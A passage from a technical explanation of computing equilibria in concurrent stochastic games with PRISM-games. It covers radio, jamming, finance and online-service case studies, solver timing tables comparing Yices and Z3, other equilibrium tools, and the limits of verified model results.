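For the zero-sum comparison, suppose users 2 and 3 only want to block user 1. They do best to transmit together, which lowers user 1's chance from 0.95 to 0.5, and they have energy to do this in ten slots. User 1 has ten transmissions and 19 slots that count. As in the two-slot game, both sides randomise evenly over the remaining slots, so they coincide 10 · 10/19 ≈ 5.3 times on average. User 1 can therefore guarantee

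10 · 0.95 − 5.3 · 0.45 ≈ 7.1 messages

In equilibrium, user 1 delivers at least this many messages and at most 9.5, the number it would deliver if it always transmitted alone. Hostility can therefore reduce user 1's deliveries by up to a quarter.

### Jammers, investors and customers who don't pay

For some security models, equilibrium analysis adds nothing. In the jamming model, a radio user picks one of several channels in each slot while an attacker picks a channel to jam. The user wants to get at least half of its messages through. For a model with four channels, He and Parker computed that the user can guarantee this with probability 0.84 over six slots and 0.77 over twelve. Because the attacker's goal is the exact opposite of the user's, every equilibrium gives the user the same probability.

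The two investors in the finance model compete, but their goals are not directly opposed. If the second investor and the market are both hostile, the first can guarantee a profit of about 4.33 over three months. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also gave each investor its own profit to maximise and let the market bar investors at random. In one version, the first investor's shares pay more if cashed in late and the second's pay more if cashed in early. In equilibrium, the second investor invests as soon as possible. The first waits until the shares become more likely to fall, or until the second-last month, so that it has another chance if the market bars it. Both investors earn more when they have more time and the market bars them less often.

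A concurrent game model of online services captures an attack that the turn-based version misses. Three providers share information about which users have failed to pay. In the turn-based version, each provider updates its record before the user can approach another. In the concurrent version, the user can request services from several providers at once and obtain more services without paying, because the providers have no time to warn one another.

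To measure the benefit of cooperation, Kwiatkowska and colleagues fixed one side's optimal zero-sum strategy and computed the best and worst results the other side could get. Compared with these results, at least one side gained from playing the equilibrium in every case study, and neither side lost in all but one case study. For objectives without a deadline, they also computed how much a player could gain by leaving the computed equilibrium and found zero in every case, so the convergence problems described earlier did not affect these models.

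### How long the computations take

PRISM-games solves matrix games with the linear programming library LPSolve. For bimatrix games, it can use either of two SMT solvers, Yices and Z3. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the two solvers in 2020 on single bimatrix games, with a limit of two hours. The times for finding the equilibrium with the highest social welfare are in seconds:

| actions per player | random game, Yices | random game, Z3 | majority voting, Yices | majority voting, Z3 |
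|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 45.6 | 422 | 9.9 | 22.4 |
| 16 | 2,370 | over 7,200 | 532.5 | 2,386 |

Yices was faster throughout, so the case studies use it. The number of equilibria can affect solving time as much as the number of actions. The dispersion game with twelve actions, which has over half a million equilibria, took Yices 6,368 seconds. When the same numbers were costs instead of payoffs, the game had only 4,095 equilibria and took 6 seconds.

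The stage games in the case studies are much smaller, but the software has to solve one for almost every state in every step. These are the total verification times for some of the larger models, in seconds, on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon with 16 GB of memory:

| model | players | states | transitions | zero-sum | equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12 steps | 2 | 20,450 | 1,221,074 | 7 | 12 |
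| robots, 24 × 24 grid, 24 steps | 2 | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | 232 | 1,740 |
| radio channel, 25 steps | 3 | 150,226 | 2,115,060 | – | 565 |
| online services | 7 | 714,849 | 3,465,558 | 6,805 | – |
| ALOHA, expected time | 3 | 3,334,681 | 17,834,254 | 4,151 | 2,850 |

On the larger robot grid, the solver took about 23 microseconds per state and step on average for matrix games, and about 170 for bimatrix games. Neither player has more than three actions in any state of this grid.

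The ALOHA model has the most states in the table, but each side has an average of 1.00 actions per state, so the players rarely have a choice and most stage games are trivial. The equilibrium computation was faster than the zero-sum one, which runs value iteration twice for expected rewards. The online services model has about a fifth as many states but took longer to solve, because one side has up to 16 actions and the other up to 8. The number of players affects solution time only by changing how many actions each coalition has.

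The largest game that Kwiatkowska and colleagues report combines a deadline for one phone user with an open-ended objective for another. It has 3,806,240 states and 28,950,948 transitions, including the step counter, and took about 22 minutes to analyse. When players have choices in almost every state, however, two hours is only enough for zero-sum games with hundreds of thousands of states and nonzero-sum games with tens of thousands.

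Newer measurements do not change this picture much. In January 2026, He and Parker ran some of the same models, with exact probabilities, on an Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory. The smaller robot game took 8.6 seconds instead of 12. A radio game with 33,886 states took 1,148 seconds, whereas a very similar query on a model of the same size took 193 seconds in 2020. The 2026 query limited user 1 to 20 steps instead of 25, which should have made it slightly easier, so the slowdown must have another cause.

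### Other tools for equilibria

Several other programs compute equilibria, but in 2020 Kwiatkowska and colleagues found none that did so for concurrent games with chance. PRALINE, EVE and MCMAS-SLK handle concurrent games without chance. MCMAS-SLK uses strategy logic, whose formulas can refer to strategies directly. The original radio game, which has no chance, comes from the paper that introduced PRALINE. Analysing the version with q = 1/2 requires expected payoffs and mixed strategies over a random system, which these tools do not cover.

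EVE can check whether a temporal property holds in every equilibrium or only in some, whereas PRISM-games evaluates only the one equilibrium that its selection rule picks. A safety engineer who wants to rule out dangerous equilibria as well as find a good one would need the kind of check that EVE provides.

Gambit is a general game theory package that computes many kinds of equilibria. It can solve a single stage game, or a short game tree that the analyst writes out in full, but it does not take a stochastic game as input. The two-slot radio game is short enough to write out in full, but in longer games a solver that merges nodes has a large advantage.

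### What a verified result does not cover

A verified probability holds for the model, which may be wrong. The uncounted last slot in the radio game is a small example, and the robot model has a more serious gap. On a grid with an even side length, two robots on the same diagonal never share a cell. They swap cells in the middle of the grid in a single step, which the model does not count as a crash, although real robots would collide. The modeller could fix this by recording swaps as crashes, but the model checker cannot detect that the definition of a crash is incomplete.

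Small errors in the probabilities can also change the predicted outcome. In the radio game where each user minimises its delay over three slots, a user who transmits at the same time as the other has an expected delay of 3 − 2q, while a user who lets the other go first has a delay of 2. At q = 1/2 the two delays are equal, and the best equilibrium has a total delay of 3. If q is slightly above 1/2, both users transmit at once and the total jumps to almost 4. A slightly better channel therefore leads to a worse outcome, and an engineer who measured q as 0.49 instead of 0.51 would predict the wrong equilibrium. Interval models can reveal some of this sensitivity.

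Rounding can have the same effect when two payoffs are exactly or almost equal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that solving both kinds of stage game is sensitive to floating-point arithmetic, especially when computing equilibria, and suggest using arbitrary-precision numbers instead.

An equilibrium also does not show what happens if another agent departs from its strategy. An engineer can test this separately. According to the PRISM-games *Instructions*, the software can combine a computed strategy with the game, which fixes that player's choices, and then check other properties of the result, such as how well user 1 does if user 2 turns hostile.

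Finally, the computed strategies may use information that real agents do not have. In the example with two messages per user, user 1 has to know whether user 2's transmissions succeeded. A timetable that gives user 2 the first two slots and user 1 the next two avoids this. Each user still succeeds with probability 0.81, the most it could achieve under any plan, so the timetable is also an equilibrium. But the engineer has to find it by hand, because PRISM-games cannot restrict its search for equilibria to strategies that use only what each player can observe.
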